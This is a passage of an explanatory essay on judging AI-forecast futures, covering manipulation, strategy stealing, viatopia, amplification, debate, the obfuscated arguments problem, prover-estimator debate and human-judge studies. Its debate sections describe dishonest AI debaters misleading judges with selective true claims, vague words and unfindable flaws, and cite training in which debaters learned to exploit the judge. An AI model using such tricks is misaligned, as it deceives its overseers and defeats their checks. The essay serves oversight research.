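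Deciding which possible selves to count is harder. If the list includes 999 copies of the marketer's advertisement, each differing from it by only a pixel or two, there are 1,000 enthusiasts and 999 critics, and the average rises to about 45. A sensible person would treat the near-copies as one advertisement, but it is much less clear what counts as one possibility when the alternatives are different friendships, schools or religions. Somebody has to choose how to weight them, and that person has a lot of control over the result.

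The AI also has to consider what other people might do. If it considered only its own possible actions, the marketer's advertisement might appear in every world it imagined, and every possible self would like paperclips. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to include worlds in which the marketer chose differently. The AI must then answer questions such as "what would this person think if the marketer had picked another advertisement?"

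Such predictions are fairly easy when the AI is choosing between its own actions, because it has to forecast the result of each one anyway. They are much harder when the AI has to reason about other agents that are comparing options, including future copies of itself. The AI may know that a competitor is trying to influence people but be unable to work out any of the specific plans the competitor considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning the AI uses to predict a competitor's success will also let it predict these alternatives. They consider this plausible but far from certain, and think counterfactual predictions could remain an open problem even if someone solved ELK.

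### When most possible selves go wrong

Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own safeguard, using their case of unfamiliar air that slowly damages people's reasoning. An AI that imagines people living in 1,000 different atmospheres might find that they stay sane in only 20. If it goes by the average, it will treat the conclusions of the 980 deranged populations as the proper result of human reflection, and the 20 sane populations as victims of an unusual influence.

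The paperclip advertisement and normal air look the same to the AI because each is a rare condition that leads to a rare conclusion. The advertisement corrupts people's reasoning, while normal air makes it possible, but the average doesn't reflect this difference. The AI therefore needs other information about which conditions are good for thinking.

The proposed answer is to start from the average but let certain arguments override it. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles conditions people have lived in before, so they are more likely to reason well in it. The AI wouldn't need to know why a change in the air affects the brain. If it was unsure whether a change was safe, it could shield people from it, or agree with other AIs to introduce it slowly. It shouldn't simply favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include somebody's efforts to manipulate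 people.

This rule works well for air, which people want to stay as much like today's as possible, but less well for ideas. Good education, reliable statistics and the company of people from other cultures are all recent and unusual, and they probably improve people's judgement. Moral insight can be rare too. A slave trader in 1750 might have had the meeting or read the book that convinced him slavery was wrong in perhaps only one in 1,000 of the lives he could have led. Averaging over those lives would favour the selves who were wrong over the one who was right, and so would a preference for familiar conditions.

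A judge can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which influences to welcome. The reply to Uesato suggests something like this. The judge would draw up a whitelist of things they wanted to be influenced by, such as talking to old friends or reading history, instead of examining each of the AI's actions for signs of manipulation. The slave trader could have put books by former slaves on his list, if he had been willing to. People already do this informally when they choose a school for their children. Drawing up a whitelist takes much less foresight than judging a whole future, but the judge has to be wise enough to include influences that will make them uncomfortable.

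### Can people stay reasonable for that long?

Wei Dai, whom Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety, is a persistent critic of relying on future people's judgement. One of his worries is that human values may stop working properly in new conditions, much as a machine-learning system can fail on examples unlike those it was trained on. For example, people's sense of fairness developed in a world where everyone had one body and roughly the same lifespan, so it may give strange answers about a population of copied minds, and more thought might not improve those answers.

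A slow chain offers some protection, because each delegate faces conditions only slightly different from the last one's. But this protection depends on how much changes between handovers, and a short time between them may not keep the change small. If an economy of ems doubled every week, next year's self would live in an almost unrecognisable world. The people in the chain would then have to slow the world down or shelter themselves from it. The reply to Uesato relies on something like this. Its author argued that people's reasoning doesn't have to improve as fast as AI does, because AI can defend them and give them time and space to become wiser.

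Wei Dai's other objection is that people form their views in competition with one another. The reply to Uesato credits Dai with pointing out that this makes a whitelist hard to write. People need friends, critics and public debate to think well, but many of those they argue with are trying to win votes, customers or status. If those people have AI advisers, it may be almost impossible to separate the social influences one wants from manipulation. Someone might reasonably put "conversations with my neighbours" on the whitelist without knowing that a neighbour's AI writes everything he says about politics. AI systems outperformed elite debaters in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a movement that refused to use them would probably lose supporters to one that used them.

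Competition can also affect whom people choose as delegates. In a comment on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), Wei Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. A politician whose career depends on certain beliefs has good reason to prefer a future self who will never question them. Such a politician could pass every test in the chain by being safe, well fed and sincere, and by choosing the delegate after careful thought.

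These objections are serious, but most of them apply to every proposal that leaves people in charge. Christiano similarly thought that delegates regretting their early reflection was a problem for basically any approach. The objections are stronger against the comparison with ordinary life. People in the past could make moral progress slowly because nobody had the means to interfere with everyone's thinking at once. If AI systems provide those means, the chain will be less reliable than it used to be, even if each person is just as careful.

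One response is to delegate to an AI instead. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for handing important decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous errors. ARC's scheme lets a judge delegate to a machine, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this because they think it is more important that people who prefer to go slowly can do so without becoming irrelevant. The judge would also have to recognise a wise AI, which may be no easier than recognising a good future.

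### The price of waiting

The chain works only if people can wait without falling too far behind those who don't. Suppose two groups each control half the world's resources. One group's AI uses a little of its resources to keep people safe and give them time to think, so its resources grow by 9% a year, while the other group's resources grow by 10%. After a century, the careful group has only about 29% of the total. If its resources grow by 8% a year instead, it has about 14%.

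Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe is relatively easy, but they don't estimate the resources it would take. If it takes a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the economy, that amount soon becomes negligible as the economy grows. People's AI also doesn't need to plan for the distant future unless it faces a rival that is doing so. If no AI can gain long-term influence, people lose nothing when theirs doesn't try.

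Strategy stealing is weakest when the rival has an option that a careful group would refuse. A group that doesn't mind killing people can threaten to release a virus, but a careful group that copied this strategy would defeat its own aim of keeping everyone safe. The rival can also persuade people by any means that work, while the careful group must protect the judgement of the people it serves. In these cases, the two sides don't have equal power even if they have the same intelligence and resources.

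Resources held for people are also useful only if people can still control them. In the milder scenario of gradual disempowerment, people live comfortably but can no longer change what the economy does. An AI could follow the scheme faithfully for decades while the people it serves lose the habits and institutions they need to give it instructions. Each delegate would have to check for this loss, as well as whether their successor had eaten.

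Waiting also causes harm. While later people work out what is good, the AI provides the basics "based on human current moral views", which today permit factory farming. If the people in the chain take 50 years to conclude that this is wrong, animals will have suffered enormously in the meantime. A judge may still think the delay worthwhile, because acting early on a mistaken moral theory could be worse and harder to undo, but the decision to wait already depends on a view about whose interests count.

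### Aiming for a good stopping place

William MacAskill proposes a similar strategy for whole societies. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines *viatopia* as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. MacAskill thinks people can recognise a society that is in a good position to choose its future, even if they don't know what it should choose. Similarly, adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know they will see more from higher ground. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser descendants, as many earlier utopias now look to us.

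His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very little risk of catastrophe. The society should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. He and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted one version, the *long reflection*, in which a safe and stable world takes time to work out what a flourishing society would be. He thinks that with enough help from AI, this might not take very long in calendar time.

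A footnote to the version MacAskill posted on the Effective Altruism Forum defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as 0, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would meet this definition. A society certain to become a common-sense utopia might not, if that utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future. Allowing a 45% chance of extinction fits badly with MacAskill's own list, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe. For moral views that reject such numerical comparisons, he offers a different definition that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That definition is closer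 to what most people would want from a safe stopping place.

Viatopia and ARC's chain both let people today avoid judging the far future. The chain specifies whose opinion an AI should follow at each step, and checks people one at a time. Viatopia describes the conditions under which a whole society could be trusted to decide, so it addresses some of the competition between people that the chain leaves out. Viatopia doesn't require an AI to predict anybody's choices, but it gives the AI much less precise instructions.

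Wei Dai doubts that the reflective part of the list is achievable. His comment on MacAskill's essay says that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how to do philosophy correctly, convincing enough for everyone to accept. This standard may be too high. Societies have sometimes improved while most of their members disagreed about why, and a society that can still change its mind doesn't need everyone to agree at the start. But he is right that anyone who wants better arguments to win needs a way to tell which ones are better.

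Another commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. For some items on the list there is a good answer, because a judge can check whether a predicted society is rich, peaceful and well protected against pandemics, and an honest predictor could say whether its citizens would be able to reverse a major decision. Mathers also points out that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth, which a judge could look for too. It is harder to judge whether people's views are changing because of good arguments. If a forecast showed a society that had debated for fifty years and now agreed that families were a mistake, today's judge would have to decide whether better arguments had won or only more persuasive ones.

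## Can AI assistance make today's judges good enough?

Uesato and the ARC author who replied to him agreed that people in 2022 could not judge realistic futures, but disagreed about how much better people's judgement would have to become. Uesato thought avoiding manipulation required much stronger foresight evaluations, and hoped AI could help provide them through methods called amplification and debate. The ARC author thought evaluations about as hard as planning tomorrow would be enough, and expected them to have little in common with the hard parts of amplification and debate.

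ARC and Uesato gave the judge different jobs. In ARC's chain of delegates, people grow wiser at their own pace, so their judgement doesn't have to improve as fast as AI does. Uesato was also considering a system in which the predictor forecasts only a few well-defined observations, and people with AI assistance work out which actions are best. They have to understand why an action is good, which gets harder as AI finds cleverer actions. Uesato did not think this approach could keep up indefinitely, but he saw a good chance that it would stay competitive for a very long time, even after AI had begun to transform the world.

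ARC's answer is convincing as long as people can postpone hard decisions. Suppose an AI proposes releasing a microbe that would protect crops from drought, and warns that a rival company will release its own version next month. Today's judge can't leave the decision to a wiser delegate in 2040, because by then one microbe or the other will have spread everywhere. If such deadlines are common, human judgement does have to keep pace with AI.

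### Is checking easier than devising?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that people cannot check the plans of an AI much more capable than they are. Such a plan is useful because the AI knows something people don't, and without that knowledge they can't work out everything the plan would do. Nate Soares, from the same institute, gives the example of a plan containing long DNA sequences that supposedly code for a tiny protein factory, where it would be very hard to confirm that they do this and nothing else. He adds that a real plan branches. It may tell the AI to build a laboratory, run experiments and use the results to decide what to do next, so anyone who approves it is also trusting the AI's later decisions.

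The usual reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. No known computer can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a phone given the factors can instantly confirm them by multiplying. Judging forecasts also avoids part of Soares's objection. The judge doesn't have to decode the DNA or follow every branch, because the predictor does that and shows where the plan leads.

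The comparison with factoring no longer holds when the judge has to decide whether the predicted future is good. Wrong factors give the wrong product, and a faulty program usually fails some test. The predictor can run similar tests on matters of fact, such as how many children in the forecast survive to the age of five. But today's judge doesn't know of any test that flourishing passes and flourishing-prime fails.

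AI advice may not close this gap. In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director (evidently Christiano) writes that even optimists expect human monitoring of AI to fail eventually, once people can't trust the advice they get and can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. He says nobody knows when that will happen. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

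### Splitting the question into parts

*Amplification* divides up a question that is too big for one person. As the researcher Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers would first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person could then answer a bigger question by giving parts of it to the model and combining the results. A second model would learn to imitate the person and the first model working together, so it could take on bigger parts. Each repetition would add a level, until one model could do the work of an enormous hierarchy of people.

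In the earlier example of the society without families, the judge wants to know whether anyone manipulated people's preferences. An assisted judge could ask when attitudes changed, what people were reading and hearing at the time, who paid for it, and what those who had grown up in families thought. Each question splits into smaller ones. For example, "Who paid for it?" becomes separate questions about schools, films, and AI companions. The splitting continues until someone could answer each part in ten minutes with the predictor's help. If every question has ten parts and the splitting goes six levels deep, there are a million small questions. One person would need about 19 years without sleep to answer them, but trained models could do it quickly.

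Amplification could expose manipulation that no single reader of the forecast would notice, such as one company quietly funding most of the films that mocked family life. It works much less well if every part is innocent. If AI companions changed people's minds through a million remarks, each of which a good friend might have made, the answer to every small question would be that the remark was ordinary. The manipulation lies in the selection of remarks, so amplification finds it only if someone asks about the selection. The predictor may not reveal it unprompted either, because narrow elicitation allows it to attribute such influences to chance.

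### Having two AIs argue

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, needs far fewer questions because an opponent looks for the weak point. Two AIs of similar ability defend different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent objects to a step that relies on a library of existing code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check which version is in use without having read the program.

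In a debate about the society without families, one AI might claim that people freely chose this arrangement over three generations. Its opponent could object that most of those people had attended schools run by a single company. If the first AI answered that parents could have picked other schools, the opponent might say that the others had all closed by 2060. The judge would then ask the predictor how many of those other schools were open that year. Even if the full argument could be broken down into a million small questions, the judge might have to settle only one of them.

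Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge of limited ability could in principle settle extremely complex questions this way, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and new rules stopped some of them. For instance, a debater could make only true claims that together gave a false impression, so the rules let the opponent challenge that impression as well as the individual claims. Debaters could also use a vague word and decide later what they had meant by it, which would be tempting with a word like "manipulated". In a debate between AIs, the opponent could expose this by questioning a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which would not know how the argument had continued.

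### Arguments with a hidden flaw

One trick had no remedy. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, although neither side can find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and illustrate it with a huge number that is not prime. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a quick test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to say which. Almost none of the ranges contains a factor, so a judge who checks a few of them will probably not find the mistake.

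Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because its two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart. An honest argument could also be long and depend on every step. One had around 30 claims when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

An AI could defend a manipulated society in the same way, by dividing its history into 10,000 influences and claiming that each was harmless. If ten were harmful, a judge who examined 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding one. The honest opponent might be sure that something was wrong, because people's opinions kept moving in the direction that suited one company, but be unable to identify the harmful influences. A debate about a society that nobody had manipulated could look almost identical,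 with one AI vouching for all 10,000 influences and the other insisting that a few unidentified ones were harmful.

The honest side may also know something that it can't explain. Experts are often rightly 90% confident for reasons that depend on experience or concepts a layperson lacks, so the layperson can't check them step by step. An argument that a layperson could follow may exist, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it can be too long for even the AI to write out, although the AI's own argument is short.

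### Rewarding honest doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the debaters different tasks. A *prover* splits its claim into parts, and an *estimator* says how likely each part is to be true. The prover picks a part whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part further. A person judges the last part. After its opening answer, the prover gains points only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

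Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess which part is false, so it usually picks a true one, where the estimator is off by 0.1. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error is 0.01. Hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover, because it can't use the flaw against the estimator.

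An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some fairly small number *ρ*. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study adds at most a 4% doubt about the majority. An argument that requires all 10,000 influences to be harmless has a *ρ* of 10,000, so a 0.01% doubt about each one could add up to a 100% doubt about the conclusion.

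An honest AI defending a society that nobody had manipulated would therefore do better to gather independent evidence, such as the views of people in twenty countries who had lived both ways. If it has no stable argument, it loses even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That seems right if the judge has other good futures to choose from, but the rule could exclude good futures whose history is too complicated to defend.

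The guarantee is also limited to average results over many debates, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in each one. The proven bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to split each claim into only a few parts. The proof also assumes that people judge the last part correctly. If they reliably get it wrong, a perfectly run debate will lead them to the wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

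### How well people judge debates

The newest evidence is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which tested 507 people. Each person chose between two statements on an obscure scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the subject. Most then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and chose again. Others had a *consultancy*, in which they could question a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

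| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then answering a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of people who had read a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers (p = 0.028), but participants started well below chance and were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and that many guessing at random would do at least this well about one time in eleven. Voting produced the best results, though Carro and colleagues calculated these by regrouping answers from other parts of the experiment. Discussing the debate with others did not help further, as 63.0% were right before and 62.2% afterwards. People who rated their confidence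 at 85 or more out of 100 did better, answering correctly 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgements met that standard.

AI judges benefited less from debates. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but other models showed no significant gain unless the experimenters had first told them what to believe. When the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after. This matters for amplification, in which models stand in for people, because any number of debates might fail to correct a mistaken belief that all the models share.

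Earlier studies suggest something similar. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people in 448 debate sessions judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately than people who heard from one AI. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single AI disagreed with them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that one persuasive AI can change many people's minds, and a debate at least includes an opponent to answer it.

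Carro and colleagues surveyed earlier research and found that debate helps when the debaters have read a text the judge cannot see, but does not reliably help otherwise. This is encouraging for ARC's plan, because the predictor contains many facts the judge lacks. The evidence on using debate to train AI is more mixed. In one 2026 experiment, training with debate reduced cheating compared with a standard method. In another, the debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

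### Reading the predictor directly

Researchers could also try to read the predictor's own model of the world instead of relying on AIs' arguments. A more ambitious form of ELK would cover facts that people don't yet have the concepts to ask about. For instance, it might reveal that an AI companion's remarks had led a man to give up his family, and that almost any other set of remarks would not have, even if each remark looked ordinary. The judge might have to learn new ideas to understand the explanation, much as people who believe in miasma would have to learn about germs.

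This would be easier if the predictor represented the world using roughly the same concepts as people do. Researchers could then find where it represents what each person wants, and trace a change of mind to its causes. But language models have not always matched human concepts this closely. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome.

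Even a tidy model may have no part that represents manipulation. Researchers would probably have to train a tool on cases they were sure about, such as fraud and brainwashing. The tool might learn to recognise manipulation, or it might learn to recognise influences that people today would object to if they saw them. Both would give the same answers on the training cases, but they would differ on manipulation too subtle for people to object to. This is again the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, and it is harder than in the vault because nobody can collect examples of manipulation that people can't recognise.

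### ARC's later research

ARC has moved away from working on ELK directly. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a shift to what ARC calls the *matching sampling principle*. People normally estimate how often a neural network does something by running it on many sample inputs. ARC wants to calculate this from the numbers inside the network instead. The principle is a conjecture that for any kind of network, some such calculation does at least as well as sampling when averaged over networks with random settings.

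Sampling misses rare disasters, but Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that a calculation might estimate the danger before anyone has seen an example. ARC already has a method that beats sampling on one simple kind of network with random settings, and it has launched a public contest to improve it. Trained networks are much harder, and ARC hopes to handle them by watching them during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

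If this worked, the judge would be much less vulnerable to unknown facts. Suppose a model learned that a new chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The estimate would account for the damage even if no person knew about it. But *Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. ARC's executive director thinks everything a computer does very probably has a good explanation, but that explaining a behaviour is more likely than not to be much harder than finding it in the first place. This is closely related to the question about checking and devising.

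An estimate of how often a model will cause a catastrophe also requires a definition of catastrophe. Winer lists "something to align to" among the ingredients ARC still needs, by which he means a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, even if it is too slow to use in practice. People might manage to define an AI coup well enough for this purpose, but flourishing-prime is a problem because they can't define what is wrong with it. The judge's score, *H*(*t*), would be a poor substitute for a definition if the judge scores flourishing-prime highly.

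Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's programme and says researchers won't be able to test ideas about it for years. The version he finds most plausible combines deference to the user's future self with decoupled feedback. This is still essentially the answer ARC gave Uesato more than four years earlier.

ARC has also considered a tool that would detect whether results look good for the right reasons. It might distinguish a forecast in which people are healthy from one in which somebody has hacked the cameras, and perhaps ordinary contentment from engineered contentment. Winer says he can't begin to explain how the tool would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Even if the tool worked, finding an unusual cause would not prove that anything was wrong, because people in a world without disease might be happy for reasons that have never made anyone happy before.

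### If the missing piece is a moral concept

If all these methods worked, the judge would know who influenced the people without families, who profited, and how those people would have lived otherwise. It might still be unclear whether anyone had wronged them. Someone has to decide whether the influence was acceptable, as with the AI trainer that nudges a tired Diana to exercise, and learning more facts about the forecast won't settle that.

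Amplification would pass this question down to people, or models of people, who have the same gap in their understanding. If it has never occurred to any of them that a digital mind could suffer, they won't count its suffering however many parts they divide the question into. Debaters could raise the possibility and argue both sides well, but in the end the judge would have to answer a question like "does this being's pain matter?" using their existing values.

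AI could still help people improve those values. An assistant could point out that a judge condemned a forecast in which people kept dogs in tiny cages but approved another in which they did the same to pigs. The judge might decide the difference was justified, or realise it came only from habit. People have often reached new moral views this way, and the assistant doesn't need to know the right answer to notice the inconsistency.

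An AI that is good at changing people's values for the better could probably also change them for the worse, and the judge may find its arguments equally convincing either way. Several groups could each hear arguments from separately developed AIs and see whether they reach the same view. This would give some protection, though similar AIs might mislead all the groups in similar ways. Researchers could also train models only on texts written before 1700, have them debate slavery, and see whether judges trained on the same texts come to condemn it. Success would be encouraging, but slavery already had critics in 1700, and the moral errors in a predicted future may not have any critics yet.
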